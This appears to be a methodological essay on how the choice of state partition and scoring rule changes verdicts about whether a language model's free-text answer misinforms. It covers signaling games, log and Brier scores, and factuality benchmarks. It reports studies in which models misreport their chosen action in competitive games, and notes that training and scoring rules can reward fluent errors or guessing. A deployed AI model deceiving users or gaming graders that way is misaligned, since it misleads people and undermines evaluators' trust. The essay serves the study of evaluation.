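# Choosing world-state partitions for judging open-ended language model answers

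## What a deception measure needs and why open-ended answers do not supply it

Signaling theory is the study of how one party's messages change what another party expects of the world. Biologists apply it to alarm calls and mating displays, economists to persuasion, and AI researchers to language models. Measures of deception from this tradition compare the probabilities that the audience gave to the possible states of the world before a message with those it gave afterwards. By these measures, a message misled the audience if it moved the probabilities away from the truth.

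The comparison needs a definite list of possible states. A language model's answer to an open-ended question does not include one, so the evaluator has to choose a list, and different lists can lead to different verdicts on the same answer.

### The sender-receiver game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the sender-receiver game in 1969, and Brian Skyrms later built a theory of information on it. In the version Skyrms (2008) describes in *Signals*, nature picks a state at random. The sender observes the state and sends a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. The state and the act together determine what each player gets. In Lewis's own games, the players want the same thing. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, give the example of a husband who phones his wife to ask whether it is raining where they plan to meet. Both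 gain if he makes the right choice about bringing an umbrella.

Deception becomes possible when interests diverge. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis (2019; Peter Lewis, not David) describe a game in which the senders are females of an imaginary species and the receivers are males. Each female is either Terrestrial or Amphibious, with probability 1/2 each. She sends a signal, and the male then decides where to mate. The payoffs are as follows, with hers first.

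| | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 12, 6 |
| Amphibious | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

Suppose that a Terrestrial female signals "I am Terrestrial" three times in four, and otherwise sends a neutral signal that both types use equally often. An Amphibious female sends "I am Terrestrial" with probability 3/8, "I am Amphibious" with probability 3/8 and the neutral signal with probability 1/4. The male starts from a prior, the probabilities of the states before any signal, which here are 1/2 and 1/2. When he receives "I am Terrestrial", Bayes's rule gives the posterior, the probabilities after the signal:

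P(Terrestrial | signal) = (1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 3/8) = 2/3

Dry land now has the highest expected payoff for him (6.7, compared with 6 for the beach), so he goes there. If the female is Amphibious, he gets 0 and she gets 4. If he had known her type, he would have gotten 10 and she would have gotten 0.

The calculation does not depend on what the male thinks or what the female intends. Skyrms deliberately describes signals as changing the probabilities of states, without referring to beliefs, because he wants a framework that covers bacteria as well as people.

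### Misinformation and deception

Fallis and Lewis reproduce Skyrms's definitions from the published edition of his book (2010). A signal carries information about a state if receiving it changes the probability of that state. It carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of any other state. Misinformation is deception if the sender sends it systematically and it benefits the sender while harming the receiver. To decide who benefits and who is harmed, Skyrms compares each player's payoff with what that player would have received had the receiver been certain of the true state.

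An Amphibious female who signals "I am Terrestrial" sends misinformation on both counts. The probability of the true state falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and that of the false state rises from 1/2 to 2/3. By Skyrms's baseline she also benefits, and the male pays for it. Fallis and Lewis still doubt that this has to be deception. The neutral signal would have earned her 12 and misled nobody. Her average payoff as an Amphibious female is 4.5, so any process that reinforces signals with above-average payoffs would slowly weed out the false one, which earns 4. For all that Skyrms's conditions guarantee, the male was misled by accident. (They also reject the part of the definition about raising false states, though with only two states the objection makes no difference.)

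Such arguments about benefit depend on the sender's alternatives and history. The misinformation condition depends on the more basic question of which states are on the list and which of them is true. Since a sender can benefit from misinformation only if there is some, the rest of the discussion concerns this condition.

### Partitions and the people who draw them

A partition divides the possibilities into mutually exclusive cells that cover every case, so exactly one cell is true. The calculation depends on both properties. If two cells could be true together, their probabilities could add up to more than 1, and a signal might raise the probability of "another state" that was also true. If the cells didn't cover every case, the actual state might be missing, and the calculation would include no probability for it.

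In another of Fallis and Lewis's games, females are Terrestrial, Amphibious or Purely Aquatic, each with probability 1/3. These types form a partition because the modellers stipulate that every female has exactly one type. Fallis and Lewis could have split the cells further by the female's age or the water temperature, but three cells are enough because the payoffs depend only on type and place.

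The choice of states is also open when the example is a real animal. Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Skyrms and Barrett model the case with four states: a *Photinus* ready to mate, a *Photinus* not interested, a *Photuris* ready to eat and a *Photuris* not interested. Fallis and Lewis use three possibilities for the same flash: a *Photinus* in the area, a *Photuris* in the area, or neither. Both lists are sensible, and the flash itself gives no basis for choosing between them. Economists also stipulate their states. *Truth and Deception* (2026) models a sender who has to use an imperfect language, and it defines the state of the world as a single number with a normal distribution.

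In biology, the freedom to choose a partition does limited damage because the receiver's situation is narrow. The male firefly can approach or stay away, and the outcome for him depends on who is flashing. Even so, the page on this topic at PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, lists the choice of partition among the factors that decide whether a signal counts as information or misinformation.

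### What free text leaves out

Suppose a user asks a language model how to remove duplicates from a Python list while keeping the order. The model replies with one line of code, `list(dict.fromkeys(items))`, and claims that the code keeps the order, takes time roughly proportional to the length of the list, and works on any list. The first two claims are true in current versions of Python. The third is false because the code fails when the items are themselves lists.

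The model is the sender, the answer is the signal and the user is the receiver. But the user's question does not come with a set of alternatives like "Terrestrial or Amphibious", and the answer touches on several matters at once. The user may care only about the one list on the screen, which may contain only names. An evaluator could add matters that the answer bears on but does not mention, such as memory use or behaviour in old versions of Python, and there is no natural place to stop.

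A deception measure needs signals that recur as well as a list of states. In the mating game, the posterior came from the rate at which each type of female sends each signal, and only recurring signals have such rates. Models of how signals acquire their meaning also depend on recurrence, because a signal that occurs once cannot build up a record. Skyrms pictures a sender's learning with one urn for each state, holding balls of a different colour for each signal. When a signal leads to success, another ball of its colour goes into the urn. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the standard game, in which the sender likewise attaches a weight to every pair of state and message.

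Long free-text answers almost never recur. If a writer has two acceptable phrasings at each of 100 points, the answer can take 2^100 forms, or about 10^30. This makes it unreliable to estimate an answer's probability in each state by counting how often it appears there. Suppose a model has produced an answer exactly once, when the true state was S. The answer's observed frequency is positive in S and zero in every other state, so Bayes's rule gives S a posterior of 1. Counting would therefore treat every unrepeated answer as perfect information about the state, even if the answer was false.

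Fallis and Lewis reach the opposite result for a new signal. In their framework, a signal has meaning only as part of an overall strategy, so a new signal changes no probabilities. This would mean that an answer that is never repeated cannot inform or mislead anyone. Neither result fits how people read. Readers constantly learn from sentences they have never seen before, because the words recur and readers already know them.

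(There is a partial way round this. A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, so where an experimenter can write the state into the prompt, the rates could in principle come straight from the model. That might work for a house whose features the experimenter has made up. It does not work for the behaviour of Python, which an experimenter cannot vary at will, and an ordinary reader has no access to such numbers anyway.)

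An evaluator can group messages, treating all answers that amount to the same report as one signal. Or the evaluator can leave the rates aside and measure the reader's credences, the probabilities the reader actually assigns, before and after the answer. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures credences, with a second language model standing in for the reader. Both methods still depend on a partition. To decide whether two answers amount to the same report, the evaluator needs some idea of what they are reports about, and anyone asking for credences has to specify what the reader should assign probabilities to.

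### Definitions of AI deception without intent

AI researchers have taken over the biologists' approach for much the same reason that biologists adopted it: it is unclear whether the sender has intentions at all. *AI Deception* (2025), a long survey of the field, defines deception functionally, that is, by its effects. A signal is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- The receiver's action brings the signaler an actual or potential gain.
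- The action is a rational response to the belief that the receiver has formed about "the underlying state".
- That belief is out of line with the signaler's own belief.

The last condition is surprising because it compares the receiver's beliefs with the signaler's, whereas Skyrms compares the receiver's probabilities with the world. The survey adds that the receiver's belief need not be false, but elsewhere it describes deception as inducing false beliefs, which is a different test. Comparing the receiver with the signaler also makes the measure depend on the model's beliefs again, and these are hard to pin down. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) says that a change of context easily modifies them.

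The larger problem here is that the definition does not specify what "the underlying state" is. For the Python answer, it requires comparing beliefs without specifying what those beliefs are about.

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, also define deception without reference to intent, and they do have a definite set of states. They count an output as deceptive if it communicates the opposite of a truth available to the model and if a trusting recipient who acted on it would further the model's instructions. They had 18 models play games with two possible actions, A and B. In the main condition, the model chose an action and wrote a message to the other player in its own words before the other player chose. The state is the action the model had already picked.

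To compare free-form messages with that state, Taylor and Bergen had a human rater and a language model outside the experiment label each message as announcing A, announcing B or unknown. The two agreed closely (0.898 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance). A second person labelled the 846 trials out of 12,960 on which they disagreed, and the majority label was used. Eleven of the 18 models misreported their action more often in a competitive game than in a game where every payoff was zero, although the effect of the payoffs remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons in only four models.

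Free wording is therefore no great obstacle when a message answers a question with two possible answers, because sorting reduces thousands of different texts to three recurring signals. Some information is lost, since a message that steers the other player without naming an action is labelled "unknown", and Taylor and Bergen count only explicit misreports. The larger limitation is that the method relies on the game to supply the question. The Python answer contains three claims that no experimenter chose in advance, and the labels A, B and unknown cannot represent them.

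Definitions by effect are open to the objection that they ignore causes. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises this objection to a behavioural definition by Park and others, which it describes as useful for classifying risks but too coarse to show why a model behaved as it did. The objection seems right, and it matters to anyone who wants to repair the model. It matters less for the misinformation condition, because a reader who ends up further from the truth is just as misinformed whatever the mechanism was.

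### RLHF and the three main options

The choice of partition matters when testing whether training has made a model more misleading. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually follows the training stage in which a model learns to predict text. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. In the terms of the game, the rating is the sender's payoff, and it depends on how good an answer seems to the judge. The training favours accurate answers when judges catch mistakes, but it also favours mistakes that judges miss in fluent answers. Abdulhai and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and others (2024) as evidence that deceptive behaviour can persist through RLHF.

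A fair comparison applies the same kind of partition to the answers from before and after RLHF. There are three main ways to build one. Whole-answer correctness gives the answer a single grade, so the Python reply is either correct or incorrect. Claim-by-claim scoring uses the truth value of each statement, which gives eight possible combinations for the three remarks. Task success depends on what happens when the user acts on the answer, for instance whether the code passes hidden tests that neither the model nor the human judge has seen.

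## How the choice of partition changes the verdict

Suppose a user asks a language model why a nightly backup keeps failing. The answer contains three claims:

- A: old log files fill the disk.
- B: the command in the answer deletes them.
- C: the system keeps logs for 90 days by default.

A and B are true. C is false, because the default is 30 days. The user gives each claim a probability of 0.5 before reading the answer and 0.9 afterwards. She treats the claims as independent, so the probability of any combination is the product of the separate probabilities.

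An evaluator can ask several questions, each with its own partition. The table gives the user's probability for the true cell before and after the answer, and the verdict under Skyrms's rule.

| Question | True cell | Before | After | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do all three claims hold? | No | 0.875 | 0.271 | Misinformation |
| Do old logs fill the disk? (A) | Yes | 0.5 | 0.9 | Information |
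| Does the command delete them? (B) | Yes | 0.5 | 0.9 | Information |
| Is the default 90 days? (C) | No | 0.5 | 0.1 | Misinformation |
| Which combination of A, B and C holds? | A and B, not C | 0.125 | 0.081 | Misinformation |
| Will running the command make the backup work? | Yes | 0.4 | 0.8 | Information |

The user does badly on whole-answer correctness, because her probability that everything in the answer is right rises from 0.125 to 0.729 even though one claim is wrong. On the individual claims, she moves towards the truth twice and away from it once. If the evaluator cares only about the repair, the answer helped, because the default storage period doesn't affect whether the command works.

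The three claims do not settle the question about the repair. Deleting the logs might free enough space even if something else had filled the disk, or the backup might have a further fault. (The figures 0.4 and 0.8 fit the others if the user thinks that deleting the logs would revive the backup with probability 0.91 when logs are the cause and 0.69 when they are not, and that a command that fails to delete them would achieve nothing.)

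### Combining right and wrong claims

The verdict also depends on how the evaluator combines the three claims. Under the log score, a user's inaccuracy is −log₂ p, where p is the probability she gives the true cell. Certainty in the truth scores 0, a probability of 1/2 scores 1 bit, and the score grows without limit as p approaches 0. Over the eight combinations of A, B and C, the user's score worsens from 3 bits to 3.63. Because she treats the claims as independent, this score is the sum of her scores on each claim. Her scores on A and B improve by 0.85 bits each, and her score on C worsens by 2.32.

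The Brier score adds squared errors over all the cells:

Σ (vᵢ − pᵢ)²

Here vᵢ is 1 for the true cell and 0 for the others. With two cells, both have the same squared error, so it is more commonly counted only once, as McCutcheon notes. Counted this way, the user's total over the three claims worsens slightly, from 0.75 to 0.83, while the full Brier score over the eight combinations worsens much more, from 0.875 to 1.39.

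If the evaluator adds up the distances from the truth without squaring them, the total falls from 1.5 to 1.1, so by this measure the answer made the user more accurate. Her two movements toward the truth outweigh her one movement away from it. Squaring reverses this because it gives more weight to her one large error, which contributes 0.81 of the squared total of 0.83.

An evaluator who measures a reader's error by absolute distance would sometimes reward a model for bluffing. Suppose the available evidence supports a claim to degree 0.7. A reader with a credence of 0.7 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, but if a model bluffs her into certainty, the expected error falls to 0.30. With squared error, the same bluff raises the expected error from 0.21 to 0.30. A scoring rule is called strictly proper if a reader always expects her own credences to score better than any others. The log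 and Brier scores have this property, but absolute error does not.

The number of claims also affects the verdict. If the answer had included one more true claim with the same effect on the user, the figure for the true combination would have risen from 0.0625 to 0.0729. An evaluator could produce the same increase from the unchanged answer by counting one true sentence as two independent claims, so the verdict depends partly on how the evaluator extracts the claims.

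### True claims and a failed repair

In a second version of the example, the answer correctly gives the default as 30 days, and all three claims are true. But the answer doesn't mention that the backup service needs a restart before it will run again. The user runs the command, and the backup fails again that night.

Her probabilities change as before. Her probability that all three claims hold rises from 0.125 to 0.729, and this time they do all hold. Her probability for each claim moves towards the truth, and the log score for the combination improves from 3 bits to 0.46. But "running the command makes the backup work" is now false, and her probability for it rises from 0.4 to 0.8, so the answer is misinformation about the repair even though it contains no false sentence.

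Neither partition is always stricter than the other. Partitioning by whole-answer correctness classifies the answer with the wrong default as misinformation and the one that omits the restart as information, while partitioning by task success reverses both verdicts.

### Fallis and Lewis's objection to Skyrms's rule

The rules can also give conflicting verdicts when a partition has three or more cells. Fallis and Lewis show this with a shell game. A street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and lets a player turn over the third, which is empty. The player's probabilities go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0).

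Suppose the ball is under the first cup. The probability that it is under the second cup has risen, and that state is false, so under Skyrms's rule the player has received misinformation. But she has only ruled out a place where the ball is not. Fallis and Lewis argue that this must count as progress wherever the ball is, and that a rise in the probability of a false state is therefore not enough to mislead anyone.

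They add a stranger case. Let the first of three states be true, and consider these shifts:

- From (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), the second state gains, so the shift is misinformation.
- From (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) back to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the third state gains, so the return is misinformation as well.
- From (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), the third state gains, so this too is misinformation.

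Yet someone who goes from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) and then to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) has raised the probability of the true state, listed first, and lowered that of both false ones. Each step counts as bad under Skyrms's rule, but the overall change does not. Fallis and Lewis concede that this is "a very strange implication" rather than a contradiction.

The objection matters for Skyrms's argument, against Kant, that universal deception is possible. Skyrms described an abstract game with three states, in which the sender uses one signal in the first two states and another in the third. Fallis and Lewis illustrate it with their mating story, in which Terrestrial and Amphibious females send one signal and Purely Aquatic females send another. When a male receives the shared signal, his probabilities change exactly as in the shell game. Skyrms counted this as deception, and his argument against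 Kant uses a variant in which every signal deceives. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, objects that "to tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth," and that the sender has only said something weaker than what she knows.

Fallis and Lewis replace Skyrms's test with an accuracy rule, under which a signal is misleading if and only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate. They do not commit to a particular score, but the log and Brier scores give the same verdicts for the shifts above. Lower scores are better in both columns.

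| Probabilities, first state true | Log score (bits) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.58 | 0.67 |
| (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) | 1.32 | 0.56 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 1.00 | 0.38 |

An evaluator can sometimes reach a verdict without choosing a score. Fallis and Lewis consider a shift from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (7/9, 2/9, 0) when the second state is true. The shift lowers the probability of the true state, but also that of one false state. They compare both distributions with a third, (2/3, 1/3, 0), which is clearly better than (7/9, 2/9, 0) because it gives more probability to the true state and no more to either false state. The third distribution is no better than (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which gives the true state the same probability but divides the rest evenly between the false states. The shift is therefore misleading on every measure of accuracy in the literature.

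The log and Brier scores do disagree in other cases. A comment under the online essay *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* describes someone searching for an object that is equally likely to lie to the north, south, east or west. Two thirds of witnesses name the right direction, and one third name the opposite. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The searcher's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, because east and west are ruled out, but her probability for south rises from 1/4 to 2/3, so she walks away from the object. Her log score improves from 2 bits to 1.58. Her Brier score worsens from 0.75 to 0.89, because all the probability she gives to wrong directions is now on south.

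That makes the Brier score look better, but the same feature can count against it. If the first state is true, a shift from (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) to (1/3, 2/3, 0) only eliminates a false state and keeps the other two in proportion, yet the Brier score worsens from 0.875 to 0.889. *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* replies to an earlier argument by Fallis and Lewis that would disqualify the Brier score and many others as measures of accuracy. It replies partly that some false hypotheses are closer to the truth than others, and it recommends weighted scores that take this into account. (For the backup, believing 31 days would be a smaller error than believing 90, though an ordinary partition treats both simply as false.) Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, also finds the case against the Brier score hasty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic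 Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two sets of conditions on inaccuracy measures that single out the Brier score, and another that admits a whole family of measures.

An evaluator therefore has to state the scoring rule as well as the partition. The log score is easier to analyse when cells split or merge, because it depends only on the probability assigned to the true cell.

### What happens when cells split or merge

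Four elementary results cover most of what an evaluator needs to know here.

With two cells, all the rules agree. If the probability of the true cell goes from p to q, that of the false cell goes from 1 − p to 1 − q. When q is less than p, the true cell loses probability and the false cell gains it, which is misinformation under either half of Skyrms's definition. The log score worsens because −log₂ q is greater than −log₂ p, and the Brier score worsens because 2(1 − q)² is greater than 2(1 − p)². When q is greater than p, all three verdicts reverse. So an evaluator who uses a single yes-or-no question has to justify the choice of question, but doesn't have to justify using one of these rules rather than another.

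Under Skyrms's rule, refining a partition can add misinformation verdicts but never remove one. Probabilities add up to 1, so whenever the true cell loses probability, some false cell gains it. A signal is therefore misinformation exactly when some false cell gains probability. If the evaluator then splits that cell, all its parts are also false. Their total probability has risen, so at least one part has gained, and the signal is still misinformation.

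An evaluator can easily make such additions. Claim A is true, and the user's probability for it rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Suppose the evaluator adds a second matter to the partition, whether the backup service needs a restart. It does, but claim A doesn't cover this, and the user's probability stays at 0.5. Of the four resulting cells, the true one, "logs fill the disk and the service needs a restart", rises from 0.25 to 0.45, and so does a false one, "logs fill the disk and the service needs no restart". Claim A now counts as misinformation because of something it doesn't mention. The same happens to any true claim that raises the user's probability that it is true, if the evaluator adds an independent matter on which the user is undecided both before and after reading the claim.

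Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, report a related objection by the philosopher Jonathan Birch. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike, and both taste unpleasant to predators. A monarch's appearance raises the probability that the butterfly is a viceroy, which is false, so Skyrms's rule counts it as misinformation. Birch objects that the rule will generally count signals that are less than fully informative as misinformation. Such a signal avoids this only if it raises the probability of no false cell, as in the shift from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), where only the true cell gains. A free-text answer can hardly meet that condition once the partition includes matters the answer doesn't address.

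Merging cells has the opposite effect. In Fallis and Lewis's mating version of Skyrms's game, suppose the evaluator puts Terrestrial and Amphibious females into one cell and Purely Aquatic females into another. When a Terrestrial or Amphibious female sends the signal the two types share, she now raises the probability of the true cell from 2/3 to 1, so Skyrms's rule no longer counts the signal as deceptive. An evaluator using this rule could therefore get a low misinformation rate by choosing coarse cells.

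Under the log score, refining can change the verdict in either direction. The probability of a small cell is the probability of the larger cell that contains it, multiplied by the probability of the small cell given the larger one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−log₂ P(small cell) = −log₂ P(large cell) − log₂ P(small cell given large cell)

A reader can therefore improve on the coarse question but lose more on the finer distinction. In the first backup answer, her probability for claim A, which is true, rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the answer is informative if only A is considered. Her probability for claim C, which is false, also rises from 0.5 to 0.9. When both claims are considered, her probability for the true pair, "A and not C", falls from 0.25 to 0.09, and her log score worsens from 2 bits to 3.47.

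The change can also go the other way. Suppose another user is considering three causes for a failed backup: logs have filled the disk, other files have filled it, or the network is down. The logs are the real cause. An answer moves her probabilities from (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.1, 0.5). If the evaluator asks which of the three causes is at work, the answer was informative, because it raised the probability of the true cause from 0.2 to 0.4. If the evaluator merges the first two causes and asks only whether the disk is full, the answer was misleading, because it lowered the probability of the truth from 0.8 to 0.5. The Brier score also improves with three cells, from 1.04 to 0.62, and worsens with two, from 0.08 to 0.50.

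Under the log score, refining the partition to include an independent matter that a claim doesn't address leaves the verdict unchanged, because the user's probabilities for that matter stay the same. Under the Brier score, the verdict can change. Suppose a restart is necessary, but the user gives that a probability of only 0.1, both before and after reading claim A. The probability of the true pair rises from 0.05 to 0.09, but the Brier score over the four cells worsens from 1.31 to 1.49. Scoring the two matters separately and adding the scores avoids this, since the restart question then contributes the same amount both times.

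The verdict in the firefly example also depends on whether two states are merged. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* gives a male approaching a new area a 1/3 chance of finding a mate, a 1/6 chance of finding a predator that can imitate the mate's flash, and a 1/2 chance of finding nothing. Once males have adjusted to the imitation, a flash rules out "nothing" and leaves probabilities of 2/3 for a mate and 1/3 for a predator. If a predator sent the flash, the probability of the true state has risen from 1/6 to 1/3, and both the log and the Brier score improve. Fallis and Lewis accepted, with some discomfort, that the flash is then neither misleading nor deceptive. But a commenter on the essay observes that the male has become more confident that there is a mate when there isn't one, and that this seems to be why the predator chooses that signal. If the evaluator merges "predator" and "nothing" into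 "no mate", the probability of the true cell falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and the flash is misleading on every scoring rule.

(The same pair later revised their view of mimicry. Fallis and Lewis (2021), in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, offer a new account of what a signal means, on which the imitation does mislead. Merging the cells leads to that verdict without a theory of meaning, but it needs a reason to think that "mate or no mate" is the right question.)

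Merging cells never increases the amount of information in a signal, though it can change whether the signal moves the reader towards the truth. Skyrms measures the amount by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Godfrey-Smith sets out as a weighted average of the logarithmic changes:

Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of state i before the signal and qᵢ its probability afterwards. To see what merging does, suppose several cells together have probability P before the signal and Q after it. Let sᵢ be each cell's share of P, and rᵢ its share of Q. Before the merger, these cells contribute

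Σ Q rᵢ log₂(Q rᵢ / P sᵢ) = Q log₂(Q / P) + Q Σ rᵢ log₂(rᵢ / sᵢ)

After the merger, only Q log₂(Q / P) remains. The dropped sum is a Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of shares, which is never negative, so the amount of information falls, or stays the same if the shares did not change. In the example with three causes, it falls from 0.80 bits to 0.32, and the direction reverses.

The amount of information alone can't separate good answers from bad ones. In the backup example, claims A and C each carry 0.53 bits because the probability of each moved from 0.5 to 0.9, but one of them is false. Godfrey-Smith suggests comparing the probabilities after the signal with the actual state instead. If the second of three states is true and the signal leaves the receiver with probabilities of (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), he puts the signal's content one bit from the truth. This distance is the log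 score, which again depends on which cell is true.

### Is the verdict arbitrary?

An evaluator can turn information into misinformation by redrawing the cells, so the verdict may seem to describe the evaluator more than the answer. Suppose an answer raises a reader's probability for one false state and lowers it for another. If the evaluator asks whether the first state is the true one, the correct reply is no, and the answer has moved the reader away from it. If the evaluator asks the same about the second state, the answer has moved the reader towards the correct reply. A better scoring rule won't help, because each question has only two cells. Most answers with several claims probably raise the probability of one false state and lower that of another, so an evaluator who has already seen the answer can usually find a question to support either verdict.

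(The same reasoning suggests a more sympathetic reading of Skyrms's rule. A signal is misinformation under his rule exactly when there is some yes-or-no question, built from the cells, on which it moved the receiver the wrong way. In the shell game, the question is whether the ball is under the second cup. That is a reasonable thing to detect, but for a long answer it is far too easy to find.)

Evaluators can't avoid the choice by using the finest partition, because free text doesn't have one. They can always add another matter for the partition to distinguish. Even a very fine partition would work badly. Under Skyrms's rule, almost every partial answer would become misinformation, and under the log score, a mistake about the default storage period could outweigh a successful repair.

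An evaluator could instead ask whether the answer gave the reader a false belief, without measuring changes in probability. Artiga and Paternotte define deception by the function of causing a state with false content, and they distinguish this from merely hiding the truth. Under this definition, the monarch does not count as deceptive, because its colours do not have the function of making a predator represent anything falsely. But the evaluator of the backup answer still has to decide which contents to check. "The default is 90 days" is false, "old logs fill the disk" is true, and the conjunction of all three claims is false. In the version with the missing restart, the false content is "this will fix it", which the answer never states. PhilPapers lists the choice between propositional content and changing probabilities as a factor in the verdict, along with the partition and the measure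 of accuracy.

The verdict is relative to a question, but that does not make it arbitrary. "The answer misled the user about the storage period" and "the answer informed her about the repair" are both true, because they answer different questions. Once the evaluator has stated the question and the scoring rule, the result depends on the facts and the reader's probabilities, so a second evaluator with the same inputs would get the same result. The idea has a precedent in the philosophy of information. According to its abstract on PhilPapers, a 2020 paper by Stephen Mann outlines an interpretation of communication theory that makes the definition and quantity of information relative to the function of its user.

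The reply answers the charge of contradiction, but it leaves the evaluator free to pick a convenient question. A credible verdict needs a question supported by something other than the answer under test, such as the user's request. The user asked why the backup fails and presumably wanted it to work again. The first answer helped with both, so its mistake about the default hardly matters to her. The same mistake could be the most important thing in the answer for an administrator who has to keep logs for a legally fixed period. The user's interests may also differ from the sender's. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez models the two as managing one channel with separate measures of distortion, so an evaluator who bases the partition on payoffs also has to specify whose payoffs they are.

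## Judging the whole answer correct or incorrect

Partitioning by whole-answer correctness gives only two cells, so Skyrms's rule and the scoring rules agree, and most of the evaluator's work is deciding what "correct" means. People who build benchmarks of factual questions have had to define this in detail in their grading instructions.

### Writing the reference answer

Much current practice follows SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). One person wrote each question with a reference answer and a link to a supporting page. A second person answered it independently, and the question stayed in the set only if the two answers matched.

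Each question had to have a single, indisputable answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right. The writer had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead. This requirement makes the possible answers a partition, since the couple could have met both in Chicago and at the law firm, but not in two cities. The answer also had to stay the same over time, so a question about a character's partner in a television series had to name the season. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a newer benchmark that has similar rules and also excludes yes-or-no questions, because a model can guess the answer.

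After a third person had answered 1,000 of the questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was still faulty. One question asked what year an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the exhibition had shown it in two different years. When the reference answer is wrong, the grader marks a true answer incorrect, which makes the model seem to misinform.

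Such faults matter more as models improve. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions, partly by removing those whose sources conflicted. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 55.3% correctly without a search tool. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, reports 70.2% for the later Claude Mythos Preview.

### Deciding what counts as a match

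An evaluator should decide before grading how far an answer may depart from the reference. Differences in spelling and word order are easy to allow, but numbers need more thought. SimpleQA's instructions required agreement to the last significant figure of the reference answer. Haas and colleagues replaced this with a range for each question. For the number of UN Volunteers in 2019, the reference answer is 8,282, and they accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365. An answer of 8,333 went from incorrect to correct only because they had, in effect, merged many small cells into a larger one.

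Most benchmarks of this kind use a second language model as the grader, which is given the question, the reference answer and the answer to be graded. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with the grader on two. To find harder cases, Haas and colleagues had the grader mark each answer ten times with a lot of randomness, then read the answers whose grades varied most. This check takes little effort, and an evaluator can repeat it on any new set of answers.

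The grader in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) has the additional labels "partially" and "other". Two language models, given the same instructions, agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 answers, and most of their disagreements involved one of the added labels. The analysis excludes answers with these labels. This is reasonable in a study of what models can recall, but riskier in a study of deception, because half-right answers may mislead people most.

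### Refusals and hedges

SimpleQA has three grades:

- Correct: the answer contains the whole reference answer and does not contradict it.
- Incorrect: the answer contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges.
- Not attempted: the answer does not give the whole reference answer, but does not contradict it either.

Without the third grade, an evaluator would have to count "I don't know" as a wrong answer. o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini would then look about equally good on SimpleQA, where OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that they answered 24% and 22% of the questions correctly. But gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half of the questions, so it gave a wrong answer to only 26%, compared with 75% for o4-mini.

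A single summary score can bring the problem back. Wei and colleagues combine the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly, using a kind of average called the F-score. With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n not attempted, it comes to

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

A model can gain by guessing even when it is less than 50% sure, which is the threshold they give. Turning a refusal into a guess adds 1 to the F-score's denominator and, if the guess is right with probability q, adds 2q to the numerator on average. The guess therefore raises the expected score whenever q is greater than F/2, where F is the score before the guess. A model with an F-score of 0.44 gains from any guess that it is more than 22% sure of.

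Their alternative gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −p for a wrong answer. Guessing then has a higher expected score than refusing only when q, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than p/(1 + p), which is 0.9 if p is 9. The evaluator has to choose p, but the choice is visible.

Hedged answers are harder to grade. Suppose the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children. SimpleQA's instructions count "Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" as correct. They count an answer as incorrect if it offers Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia, without choosing between them. Haas and colleagues changed the grade for that second kind of answer to "not attempted", so that a model would never earn credit by listing guesses.

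Neither "correct" nor "incorrect" quite describes the list's effect on a reader. If she gave each of the three pairs a probability of 0.1 before reading the list and 0.3 afterwards, her log score improved from 3.32 bits to 1.74. But under Skyrms's rule the list is misinformation, because it also raised the probability of two false pairs.

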